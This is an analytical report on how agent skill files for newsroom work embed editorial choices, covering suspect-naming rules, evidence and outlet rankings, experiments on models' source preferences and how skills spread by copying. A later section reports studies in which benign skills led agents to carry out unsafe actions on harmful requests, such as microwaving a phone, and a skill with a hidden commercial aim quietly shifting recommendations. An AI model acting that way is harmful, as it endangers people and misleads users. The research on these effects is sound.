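The digest skill tells its agent to "Name anyone charged with a crime." Naming suspects lets the public check whom the police are arresting and keeps suspicion from falling on others who fit the description. But it can also leave people publicly linked to a charge for years after a court has acquitted them. News organisations and courts in different countries have weighed these considerations differently.

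In 2021, the Associated Press, the American news agency, announced that it would stop naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes when it was unlikely to cover the case beyond the arrest. Its main reason was that these stories stay online indefinitely, while the agency rarely reports it when prosecutors drop the charges. The policy doesn't apply to serious cases, such as violent crime or abuse of public trust.

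Under guideline 8.1 of the German Press Code, the press may publish details that identify a suspect only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs the suspect's interest in protection. This test applies to every case, including serious ones. Editors consider, among other things, how serious the alleged offence is, how strong the suspicion is and how well known the suspect is. The code is self-regulatory, and the German Press Council enforces it through reprimands.

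In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that, under English law, people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. Bloomberg had reported the contents of a confidential letter in which a British authority asked another country for help investigating ZXC, a business executive. A publisher can still argue that the public interest outweighs a suspect's privacy, so the ruling doesn't ban such reports. Media organisations nonetheless criticised the ruling for making it harder to report on powerful people under investigation.

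The three approaches lead to different results in ordinary cases:

| Case | AP policy | German Press Code | English privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest a shop worker over a stolen coat | No name in a brief story | Almost certainly no name | Privacy is the starting point |
| Prosecutors charge the shop worker | No name in a brief story | Almost certainly no name | The press can usually publish the name |
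| Police investigate a mayor for bribery, without a charge | The minor-crime policy doesn't apply, so editors decide | The mayor's office weighs in favour of naming | Privacy is the starting point, but public interest may outweigh it |

The digest's rule fits the English position fairly well, but in the shop worker's case it would violate AP's policy and very probably the German code. An author in London could write the rule in good faith, and someone in Leipzig could adopt it with no sign that it came from another legal system.

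Most published skills seem more likely to have no naming rule than a bad one. The jamditis collection has a long style skill, *Newsroom style guide*, and covers checking in *Fact-check workflow* and *Source verification methodology*. The same account has also published a shorter style skill, *Newsroom style*. *Journalism Skill*, by another author, covers writing, investigation and ethics. None of these, nor the crisis and analyst skills, includes guidance on when an agent should publish a suspect's name.

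| Skill | Version or date in the file | Closest instruction about names |
|---|---|---|
| Style guide, long (jamditis) | None | "Use full name on first reference" |
| Style guide, short (jamditis) | None | Surname only on second reference |
| Fact-checking (jamditis) | None | Check spelling, assess defamation risk |
| Source verification (jamditis) | 1.1.0, updated 8 May 2026 | Establish a source's full name |
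| Crisis communications (jamditis) | 1.0.0, created 26 December 2025 | None, though it covers deaths and breaking news |
| Journalist analyst (rysweet) | 1.0.0, undated | Private people have a "greater right to privacy" |
| *Journalism Skill* | Reviewed 30 April 2026 | Check spelling, weigh public interest against harm |

Without a rule, the decision depends on the model's training and the material in front of it. If a police press release names the suspect, an agent summarising it may well include the name, since it is one of the basic facts. The long style guide could encourage this, because it contains a rule to use full names on first reference and a warning against passive sentences "hiding who did what," although its example leaves five arrested protesters unnamed. Yang and colleagues found that models are least dependable on unstated requirements that apply only in certain circumstances,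 and a rule about minor suspects is one of those.

General ethical advice helps only a little. An agent that reads "minimize harm" may pause before naming a shoplifter. That phrase is in the American code of ethics that the rysweet skill summarises, but journalists who accept the code still disagree about naming people.

The long style guide also opens with the instruction "Follow AP Style," but the skill's summary of that style covers numbers, titles, dates and similar matters. The AP Stylebook has a chapter on crime, according to an opinion piece listed on Poynter's *AP Stylebook* page, but the skill includes nothing from that chapter. A model would have to get the agency's policy on naming suspects from its training data, which also includes decades of American crime stories that named people arrested for small offences.

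A skill can also cite an authority for a rule that the authority has since changed. Both of the jamditis style skills require the word "percent" after a number, although AP switched to the % sign in 2019. An outdated rule on percentages does little harm, but if a skill had copied AP's usual practice on naming suspects in 2020 and nobody had updated it, the agent would still name people whom AP no longer names.

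Another approach is to defer to the publication. The long guide ends with the advice to "Always ask about house style before writing for a new publication." That works if an editor is available, but an agent that compiles a digest overnight may have nobody to ask. The guide's examples of house style are the Oxford comma, courtesy titles and the spelling of "website", so an agent that did ask might ask only about points like these. The shorter guide leaves a space at the end for a newsroom's own rules. A German newsroom could put guideline 8.1 there, but if an adopter leaves the space empty, the agent has no rule for naming suspects.

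### How skills rank evidence

The jamditis fact-checking skill sorts evidence into three levels. Official documents, original data and expert consensus are "Strong". Named sources with direct knowledge and news reports from the time are "Medium". Off-the-record sources and social media posts are "Weak". A second copy of the skill by jamditis has the same ranking. The web page where jamditis summarises the skill adds peer-reviewed research to the top group.

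*Journalism Skill*, the other journalism skill, ranks witnesses higher. It rates primary documents "Highest" for reliability and direct witnesses and participants next, at "High". A named bystander's account of an arrest would therefore count as medium-quality evidence under one skill and high-quality under the other. Both rankings are reasonable, and someone who installed one skill would probably not know that the other existed.

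Reporters have good reasons to put official documents first. Courts and public agencies often produce records under legal duties, with penalties for falsifying them. A reader can look up the same document and check the quotation. Records also preserve details that people may forget or later tell differently, and many were written before the dispute began. For the date of a conviction or the owner of a company, the official record is usually more reliable than a stranger's post.

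A document can be strong evidence of one thing and weak evidence of another. A police report is excellent proof of what the police wrote, but in a dispute about what the police did, it is one party's account, and the label "official" hides this.

The killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 shows how badly the ranking can fail. The police department's first statement described a man who died after a "medical incident" and didn't mention that an officer had knelt on his neck. A teenage bystander, Darnella Frazier, posted a video on Facebook that showed the officer doing so. The fact-checking skill's checklist lists "Official statements/press releases" with court documents as documentary evidence, while social media posts are rated "Weak" in its table. An agent that applied those labels mechanically would at first have trusted the police statement over the video.

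As safeguards, the skill requires a search for conflicting sources and tells the user to contact the people a claim concerns. An agent could also class the video as original data, which would make it strong evidence, but that would be the agent's own interpretation because the file has no rule for evidence that fits two categories. The rysweet skill deals with the problem more directly. It warns against "Stenography", meaning uncritical reporting of official statements, and describes a government announcing its own policy as an authoritative but interested source.

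Other rules give officials an advantage in less obvious ways. The jamditis crisis skill includes a five-minute check for breaking news that lists "Check official sources" as one way to corroborate a claim. The same file's first-half-hour checklist has the agent mark eyewitness accounts as unverified but includes no such note beside the official statement. *Journalism Skill* requires two independent sources for every factual claim, except for official documents, on-record statements and direct observation. Its sample log marks a city's budget total as "confirmed" based on the budget proposal and a quote from the finance director. Both sources presumably come from the city government. Nobody is likely to dispute that figure, but an agent could copy the pattern when the city is accused of something.

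A skill author could keep most of the benefit of these rankings by having the agent first ask whether the body that issued a document is a party to the dispute. If it is, the agent would treat the document as that party's statement and look for outside evidence. Some editors would object that this invites distrust of every public body, and that agents would apply it too widely. Adding the question is therefore also an editorial choice built into the skill.

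Gen Agent Trust Hub's *fact-check-workflow* (2026), a registry audit from 10 May, rated the fact-checking skill "SAFE", but, like other security audits, it checked only for threats.

### How skills rate news outlets

An early, unnumbered version of the jamditis source-verification skill lists the website Media Bias/Fact Check in a table of "Essential tools", with the purpose "Source reliability". The site places news outlets on a left-to-right scale and separately grades their factual reporting. *Source Verification*, Amditis's web page about the skill, lists the site among "trusted verification resources". An agent that reads the table could easily take the site's grade as a fact about an outlet.

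In version 1.1.0, from 8 May 2026, jamditis dropped the site from the table and added a note calling it "one observer's editorial classification, not a peer-reviewed authority", which the agent should use as one input among several. The revision makes a previously hidden judgment visible, but it doesn't reach every reader, because the registry SkillsCat was still showing the earlier text in July 2026.

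A list of tools can also open with such a warning. Chen, writing for a technology policy centre at Princeton University, introduces a list of verification tools as "a starting point rather than an endorsement" and adds that the centre hasn't tested all of them.

Two well-known alternatives for rating sources are NewsGuard's ratings of news sites, which the company sells, and Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, which volunteer editors maintain. They differ in who judges the sources and in what the result means.

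| | NewsGuard | Wikipedia's list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Analysts with a background in journalism | Volunteer editors, in public discussions |
| What they assess | Nine criteria about a site's practices | Whether an encyclopedia should cite the source |
| Result | A score from 0 to 100 for the whole site | A category, such as "generally reliable", with a short explanation |
| Treatment of topics | One score for all of them | Separate entries for some topics |

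NewsGuard gives a site either all or none of the points for each criterion. Not repeatedly publishing false content is worth 22 points, the most of any criterion, and gathering information responsibly is worth 18. A site also gets points for correcting errors, labelling advertising and disclosing its owners. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78, within the band NewsGuard calls "generally credible" (75 to 99). Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but someone who thought falsehood should be disqualifying would design the score differently.

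Wikipedia's editors discuss a source, often repeatedly, rather than applying a formula, and the list summarises their consensus. This lets them make finer distinctions, such as treating Fox News's coverage of politics and science as less reliable than its other reporting. But the outcome depends on who joins the discussion and what they have read. The list also covers only sources that editors have argued about several times, so an outlet's absence isn't evidence of its reliability either way. An agent that took absence as a bad sign would reject most small local outlets, including the neighbourhood blog that first reported the burst pipe.

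Wikipedia's list has classed Media Bias/Fact Check, which itself rates sources, as generally unreliable because it is self-published and editors have questioned its method. An agent with the early source-verification skill would consult the site to judge reliability, while an agent that followed Wikipedia's list would not cite it.

For most outlets, the choice of rating scheme probably doesn't matter much. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they largely agreed. The schemes all tend to separate established newspapers from sites that invent stories, so a skill author could fairly conclude that any of them is better than none. The choice matters more for partisan outlets, newer ones and those in countries the raters know less well, which are also the outlets users are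 most likely to need help with.

An author can also leave the ranking of outlets to others. The *verify-claims skill* by asgraf has the agent consult professional fact-checking services, which the skill's registry page calls "trusted fact-checkers". The author has still chosen those services, and the description doesn't name them.

A more careful method is to have experts write the standard together. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews specialists, turns their reasoning into written editorial standards and calibrates an automated judge to apply them. Two experts who used the standards to assess the quality of sources in AI-written news answers reached agreement scores of 0.83 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clear written standards can therefore make experts' judgments fairly consistent.

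The same method also covers disagreements that better wording doesn't resolve, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". They refer these to a larger group of experts, and if that group can't agree, a majority vote decides. The automated judge then learns from a single label, which doesn't record how close the vote was.

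## How a loaded skill changes an agent's choices

An agent without a skill still has preferences that its model picked up in training, and they affect which sources it opens, which option it recommends and which story it puts first. If an adopter deletes the digest skill's list of approved outlets, the agent will still favour some outlets over others. A skill's effect is the difference between what the agent chooses with the skill and what it would have chosen without it.

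### What agents prefer without a skill

Several experiments have measured models' preferences among sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve language models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories, so a model that judged only the content would have chosen each outlet about half the time. Several models instead kept choosing the same outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking of outlets. Preferences tended to be weaker in parallel tests with academic journals and online shops.

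Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on a health paper, but 19% when it was on a computer vision paper. Others were hard to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name and 53% under its X handle. Asking a model which sources it preferred was also unreliable, because its answers often differed from the ranking its choices implied.

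Khan and colleagues then used real news from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version of the test, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in three more. Showing or swapping the names changed the choices substantially, and models chose right-leaning stories more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent political preference for certain stories was therefore a preference for certain outlets. The smaller models chose more evenly. All twelve models are now old, so the exact rankings may have changed.

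In October 2026, Song, Park and colleagues (2026, *Source Preference in the Wild*) tested twelve mostly newer models. The agents searched the web themselves to handle 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, and chose from up to ten results per search. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and reran each list until every result had appeared once in every position. They combined the comparisons into a rating for each site.

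Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. The researchers also paired results in which only one met a requirement, and looked at cases where the agent selected just one of the two.

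| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the agent chose the worse result (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred site | Avoided site | 68% |
| Neutral site | Neutral site | 19% |
| Avoided site | Preferred site | 2% |

Current models also tilt politically in the sources they cite. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model saw the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar took the first three articles a model cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles. The average was negative for all six models, ranging from −0.10 for Claude Fable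 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, or about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three. Hagar didn't match the articles for quality, so some of the tilt may reflect which ones answered the questions best.

### What weakens a source preference

Song and colleagues found that hiding the sites' names and web addresses weakened the agents' preferences. When they restored this information, preferred sites gained 5.8 percentage points on average and avoided sites lost 5.9. In a separate test, they kept each item's text and swapped only the source labels. The same item did better under a preferred site's label for every model in every area, by 2.5 to 64.7 points.

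Missing information made room for assumptions. When a listing had no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. The researchers therefore gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. The models chose the preferred shop between 69% and 96% of the time. Three changes had very different results:

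| Change | Effect on the preferred shop's share |
|---|---|
| Add the same suitable price to both products | Down 2.8 to 28.3 points |
| Tell the agent that the source has no relation to the price | Between down 1.1 and up 1.3 points |
| Tell the agent that the avoided shop is usually cheap | Down 7.4 to 22.5 points |

Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast. In the AllSides test, an instruction not to favour any news source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist coverage. But in a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%, and the fastest seller 69.3% of the time when told to prioritise delivery time, up from 53.9%.

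In experiments with ordinary prompts, models seem to respond much better to an instruction about what to value than to a request to ignore something. The same may hold for skills, since a loaded skill also reaches the model as text in its context. If so, a line such as "be impartial" would leave most of an agent's source preferences in place, while a line naming a criterion or an outlet could change them considerably.

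Retraining can change the preference too. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shop names. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. Balanced training brought an existing preference for Amazon close to 50%. Someone who writes or installs a skill usually can't retrain the model.

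### How skill text acts on a decision

We can describe an agent as scoring each option with a weighted sum of criteria, like the digest skill's formula, and choosing the option with the highest total. An agent without a written formula can also behave as if it had weights. This describes behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

Suppose the agent has to link to one report about the burst pipe. It can choose a national newspaper or the neighbourhood blog. In this invented case, the agent rates the newspaper 5 for detail and 9 for familiarity, and the blog 9 and 3. Without a skill, it weights the two criteria equally. A skill could change the result in several ways:

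| Situation | Weights | Newspaper | Blog | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | Detail 0.5, familiarity 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Newspaper |
| The skill changes the weights | Detail 0.7, familiarity 0.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | Blog |
| The skill adds a criterion | Detail 0.5, familiarity 0.5, first-hand reporting 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.7 | Blog |

The second row could come from a line such as "prefer the more detailed report". The third could come from "check whether the reporter was at the scene", if the newspaper rates 2 on that criterion and the blog rates 9. Whoever wrote that line may not have been thinking about small outlets.

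A skill can also break ties. If the newspaper were rated 7 for familiarity, both reports would score 6.0 without a skill, and a skill's rule to prefer local outlets would decide between them.

The Amazon experiment fits this account. The instruction to prioritise price acted like a larger weight on price, and the agent gave price less weight when it had to prioritise speed. Telling the agent that an avoided shop is usually cheap worked differently, because it changed what the agent believed about an option. A skill that calls a website "trusted" could also change the agent's beliefs, raising its rating of the site without mentioning any weight.

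### Measuring a skill's effect

Agents don't always make the same choice when they repeat a task, so a skill's effect is best expressed as a difference between probabilities:

effect = probability of a choice with the skill − probability of the same choice without it

The two conditions must have the same model, request and source material, and differ only in the skill.

Suppose, in the example, that a lead of *d* points gives an option a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Without the skill, the blog is one point behind, so the agent links to it 27% of the time. With the changed weights, the blog is one point ahead, and the agent links to it 73% of the time. The skill therefore raises the probability of choosing the blog by 46 percentage points.

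The same instruction can have a much smaller effect from a different starting point. If the blog started four points behind and the skill again raised it by two, its probability would rise from about 2% to 12%. If it started four points ahead, its probability would rise by less than two percentage points. An instruction that matches what the model already does has almost no measurable effect, but it is still an embedded choice and could start to matter if the adopter switches to a model with different defaults.

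*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of skills for software engineering, similarly describes a skill's usefulness as its marginal effect relative to the default behaviour of a particular agent and model. It advises users to test a skill in the set-up where they will use it.

A few runs are rarely enough to measure how much a skill changes an agent's choices. In the blog example, with ten runs with the skill and ten without, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 39 percentage points. With 200 runs of each, the margin would be about 9 points.

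Installing a skill has a smaller effect than loading it, because the agent may never open the file. If an unopened skill has no effect, the average effect of installing one is roughly its effect when loaded times the probability that the agent loads it. Vercel's agent opened an available skill in 44% of test cases. At that rate, a skill with a 46-point effect when loaded would have an average effect of about 20 points when installed.

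*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has no results yet, includes this distinction in its design. It runs each task without a skill, with a skill that a person has selected, and with a library from which the agent must choose. The paper treats the hand-selected condition as an upper bound on what skills contribute in practice, since a person has already found the right one. It also separates runs with and without memory of earlier work, because an agent could have learned the same procedure from a skill or from memory.

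### What with-and-without studies have found

Most studies that compare agents with and without skills measure whether skills improve performance. Some of their results also show how closely agents follow the skill author's preferences.

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers work at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry. They tested 500 published skills on about 1,000 tasks, with 19 combinations of model and agent software. Each agent attempted each task with and without the skill. A language model then graded the results against two hidden checklists, one for whether the agent had achieved the goal and one for whether it had followed the skill's preferences, including software libraries, naming rules and required steps.

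| Model | Goal, without skill | Goal, with skill | Author's preferences, without skill | Author's preferences, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |

Most agents could do the work without the skill, so the skill mainly changed how they did it. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that the relevant question is now "does the agent solve the task the way I want it to?" When someone else wrote the skill, though, the checklist measures whether the agent works the way that person wanted.

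In one task, an agent had to repair a script for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The script used an outdated command, `huggingface-cli`, and the skill gave the current one, `hf`. Without the skill, the agent used the old name throughout, for instance writing `huggingface-cli whoami` to check the user's identity. With the skill, it wrote `hf auth whoami` and didn't use the old name anywhere in its solution. This rule is a fact about the software that reasonable people wouldn't dispute, but a skill could presumably replace an agent's habit just as easily when the choice is between two current tools.

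The size of the gain partly reflects the study's design. The researchers acknowledge that they derived the checklists from the skills, which gives an agent with the skill an advantage, and that they told agents the skill was relevant. But the gain also varied between models. Kimi K2.6 gained 11 points on the author's preferences, while Sonnet 4.6 gained 37, so the same skill can affect one adopter's agent far more than another's.

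The type of instruction also matters. Skills for content and documentation raised the average score for following preferences from 35.2 to 65.5, while skills for testing and code quality raised it from 52.2 to 68.9. Shaposhnikov and colleagues' explanation for this pattern is that specific workflows change behaviour more than general principles do. If so, the digest's scoring formula would affect an agent more than a reminder to "minimize harm".

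*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of success, in which fixed computer tests decide whether each attempt passes. It gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields, along with skills that people had written independently of the tasks and that the agents had to discover themselves. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

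The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task in each condition, so chance could explain some of these cases. The researchers also read paired records of the attempts and found skills that prescribed needlessly heavy procedures or replaced a better method that the agent would have used by default. *SWE-Skills-Bench* found that a skill's templates can even override the user's instructions in the task.

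Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied why skills change behaviour. They turned records of earlier attempts at a task into a skill. Agents with the skill succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for agents given cleaned-up records of the same attempts and 59.1% for agents given neither. A language model then classified how the skill had affected each run. The skill gave the agent a procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. Skills therefore seem to work mostly by settling how an agent proceeds, and many of the choices embedded in them are about how to proceed.

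In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main pattern was that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Some agents followed plausible advice mechanically, missed a condition or kept an assumption that no longer held. The category includes both agents that followed the skill too rigidly and agents that didn't follow it enough, so it doesn't show how common either problem is.

The last step in a skill can affect when an agent stops working. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill that ended with a step to "commit and document" the work. The agent with the skill stopped there, while the agent without it continued and ran checks that the task's tests depended on. The skill's author may have meant only to list the usual steps, but the agent treated the last one as the end of the job. This example comes from a single pair of runs.

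Agents may also read skills that weren't intended for the task. Jiang and colleagues gave agents libraries of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. As the library grew, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success stayed roughly level. With a large library, the choices of several skill authors could therefore affect one piece of work.

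### Changes that success scores miss

A success score measures whether an answer is acceptable, so it can't detect a switch from one acceptable answer to another. Suppose the agent links to the newspaper in 73 of 100 runs without a skill and to the blog in 73 of 100 runs with it. Both reports may be accurate and both links may work. The agent would then score 100% in each condition on a test of accuracy and format, and the skill would appear to have no effect.

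Loading a skill can make an agent fail a task or finish it less efficiently. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with different skills or none, keeping the model and the tests the same. They identified 307 cases in which a skill had made things worse. In 125 of these, the agent failed a task that it could pass without the skill or with a similar one. In the other 182, both attempts passed, but the attempt with the skill in question took longer and used more text, and at least one of these measures more than doubled. Comparing pass rates alone would not have revealed any of these 182 cases. In 67 of them, the cause was excessive checking, often because the agent treated a checklist in the skill as mandatory.

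Dong, Gao and colleagues could find these cases because they recorded time and text as well as success. A skill that changes which story leads a digest may leave all three measures unchanged. To detect that change, a researcher has to record and compare which options the agent chose. The same comparison could help adopters inspect a skill before using it.

*A Finger on the Scale* (September 2026) found that a skill serving an undisclosed commercial aim can shift an agent's recommendations while its outputs stay valid.

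### Harmless skills and unsafe actions

A skill can also affect decisions that its author never addressed. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested skills that described ordinary procedures and contained no harmful aims or deliberately unsafe instructions. They gave five models ordinary requests and related harmful ones, with and without the skills. The tasks included using online services, operating a computer and handling objects in a simulated home.

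The skills raised the success rate on ordinary requests by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of runs with an unsafe action on harmful requests by the same amount. In one example, an agent without a skill refused to put a mobile phone in a microwave. With a skill that gave general guidance on carrying out tasks, the agent recognised the danger but still put the phone in and turned the microwave on.

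The researchers also followed individual requests, and these results correspond to one of the models, Qwen3-30B. Of the 151 harmful requests that the agent had handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action with them. Of the 165 it had handled unsafely, it handled 11 safely with skills. Repeating the tasks would probably change some outcomes in both directions, but chance alone wouldn't be expected to produce such a lopsided result. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so a measure of completed harm would have missed them.

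Relevant skills led to more unsafe runs than other added text did, so the extra text in the agent's context doesn't explain the whole effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues replaced the relevant skills with unrelated text of the same length, or with skills drawn at random from the same collection. The average rate of unsafe runs was 39.1% with unrelated text, 43.4% with random skills and 53.4% with relevant ones. In further tests with Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate by 7.7 to 19.4 percentage points.

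In terms of the weighted account, the agents behaved as if the skills gave more weight to finishing the task, although nothing in the files told them to care less about safety. The five models are fairly small, and stronger ones may react differently. Still, editorial skills could have a similar side effect, though nobody appears to have tested this. For example, detailed steps for producing a digest on time might make an agent less likely to stop and ask whether it should name a suspect.

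### Editorial and political choices

No published experiment appears to have measured how a skill changes an agent's editorial or political choices. The closest evidence comes from the midterm election study, which tested short notes about the user, of the kind many agents store as memories from earlier conversations. Hagar kept the questions and search results the same across 3,000 runs and changed only the note.

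A note that the user liked to read a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three citations, even though the note contained no instruction to cite it. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna put that publisher among its first three citations in 58% of answers, up from 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 78% of answers, up from 24%. The Claude models already cited most of the available articles, so the note mainly moved the preferred publisher higher in their citations. A note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect.

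Less direct notes also affected which articles the agent cited. Telling the agent that the user was a Republican moved the balance of citations to the right by 0.125. When an answer cites three articles, replacing a left-leaning one with a right-leaning one moves the balance by two thirds, so the note had about the same effect as making that replacement in one of every five answers. Telling the agent that the user was a Democrat moved the balance to the left by a smaller amount, which could have been due to chance.

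Another note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It moved citations to the right by about as much as the Republican note. It also made Claude Opus 5.5 cite the article with the false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited those articles in any condition. A citation puts the claim in front of the reader, even if the answer doesn't endorse it.

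A skill that names preferred outlets gives a more direct instruction than these notes, so its effect could well be as large or larger. This is an inference, because a note describes the reader, whose tastes a model may try to suit, while a skill sets out how to do the task. Hagar's software also excludes any skills installed on the researcher's computer from the experiment, so none of the 3,000 runs tested one.

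## How skills are copied from one user to another

An author's choices can affect a stranger's agent only if the stranger gets a copy of the skill. A code repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them, and often someone copies the skill's folder from one repository to another. The source may be the author's own repository, somebody's catalogue, or a copy of a copy.

### From Vercel to other people's catalogues

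The skill `web-design-guidelines` shows several steps of this route. Vercel keeps a long list of rules for designing websites, and announced in *Web Interface Guidelines now available as an agent command* that readers could install the rules for their agents with a single command. The registry skills.sh first recorded the skill on 19 January 2026 and shows about 840,500 installations (*web-design-guidelines*, 2026).

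The skill's main file is only a few lines long. It has the agent download Vercel's current rules from a web address, check the user's files against them and list the problems by file and line. Few people would object to some of the rules in Vercel's *Web Interface Guidelines*, such as making everything work from the keyboard. Others are house style, such as using title case for headings and buttons, preferring "&" to "and", and writing "Something went wrong" rather than "Your deployment failed" in an error message. Vercel puts these style rules under a separate heading and warns that they "aren't universal guidelines."

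The file that people copy contains only the address of the page with the rules, not the rules or this warning. Vercel can therefore change what every copy does by editing that page, and an adopter who compared their copy with the original would see no difference. Most skills instead include their rules in the folder that people copy, so each copy keeps the rules it had when someone made it.

Other people have since copied the skill into their own collections, with different information about its origin. SkillsMP's *web-design-guidelines* entry is for the copy in a collection called Open Design. It has a new description, credits Vercel's engineers, and lists a different source repository from the one on the skills.sh page. The origin of another copy, in a project called kgx-web, is clearer because its *web-design-guidelines* page on skills.sh has the label "Originally from vercel-labs/agent-skills".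 But the label is on the page, so someone who copies the folder directly from the project may never see it.

The author line inside a skill can mislead too. A user called Charlie85270 published a copy that still named Vercel as the author. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *web-design-guidelines* (2026), an automated security audit dated 13 March, classed this as impersonation and rated the copy a medium risk. But an honest copier might well leave the line in place to credit Vercel. One author field can't show both who wrote a skill and who republished it. The problem gets worse when someone edits the text, because the original author is then credited with instructions that somebody else wrote. SkillsMP's *web-design-guidelines* entry for another copy shows changed wording under a header that still lists Vercel as the author and 1.0.0 as the version.

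### Lost names, versions and reasons

Most skills have even less information about their origin. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million skills listed in the SkillsMP catalogue in June 2026. More than 99% had a name and a description, but only 20.12% included a version and 11.25% a licence.

A skill's name is a poor guide to where it was copied from. In the same data, 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all shared names belonged to skills with different contents. Someone who searches for the original of `code-review` may find many unrelated skills, and renaming a copy removes the most obvious link to its source.

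Some publishers keep good records. In the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* describes, all 163 skills have a version and 159 name an author, including 24 from outside contributors. Installation software can also help. According to its *Lock files*, Skills CLI records where each skill came from, its path in the source repository, a fingerprint of the folder and the installation date. However, the recorded source may itself hold a copy, and someone who copies the folder by hand creates no such record.

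An author's reasons are easier to lose than the author's name, because they are often recorded outside the skill. Suppose the city news digest's author gave conflict a weight of 0.3 because the council was in a corruption scandal, and explained this in a commit message. Copying the skill's folder doesn't copy the commit message. Three repositories later, someone in another city is using the 0.3 weight and can't find out that it was meant for one unusual year.

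Reasons kept in a separate file are safer only if the copier takes the whole folder. A physicist who copied just the SKILL.md from Duncan Brown's version of the scientific writing skill would leave behind his record of what he changed and why. A copy also lacks anything added to the original afterward, so anyone who copied jamditis's source-verification skill before May 2026 doesn't have its warning about Media Bias/Fact Check.

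Some copiers have a motive to hide a skill's origin. *SkillCODER* (2026), a paper on copyright in skills, notes that people can repackage a free skill and sell it without the developer's consent, and cites several reports of widespread unauthorised copying on the registry ClawHub.

### Exact copies

*GitSkills*, published in August 2026, contains the broadest count of copies. Destefanis and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for files named SKILL.md. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split the search by file size into slices small enough to retrieve in full. They collected 3,797,117 files from 282,200 repositories, over ten times GitHub's own estimate of about 349,000 files.

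They then computed a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one character does. The files had 1,877,981 distinct hashes, so the remaining 50.5% of files were exact copies. This calculation counts one file in each identical group as the non-copy, without identifying which was the original, so well over half of the files could be identical to at least one other.

The count is a lower bound on the number of skill files because it leaves out private repositories and some public ones. *GitSkills* also compares only the main file, so it would count two copies of the digest skill as identical if they had the same SKILL.md but different lists of approved outlets in `references/outlets.md`. With those different lists, one agent might report the burst pipe while the other never finds the story.

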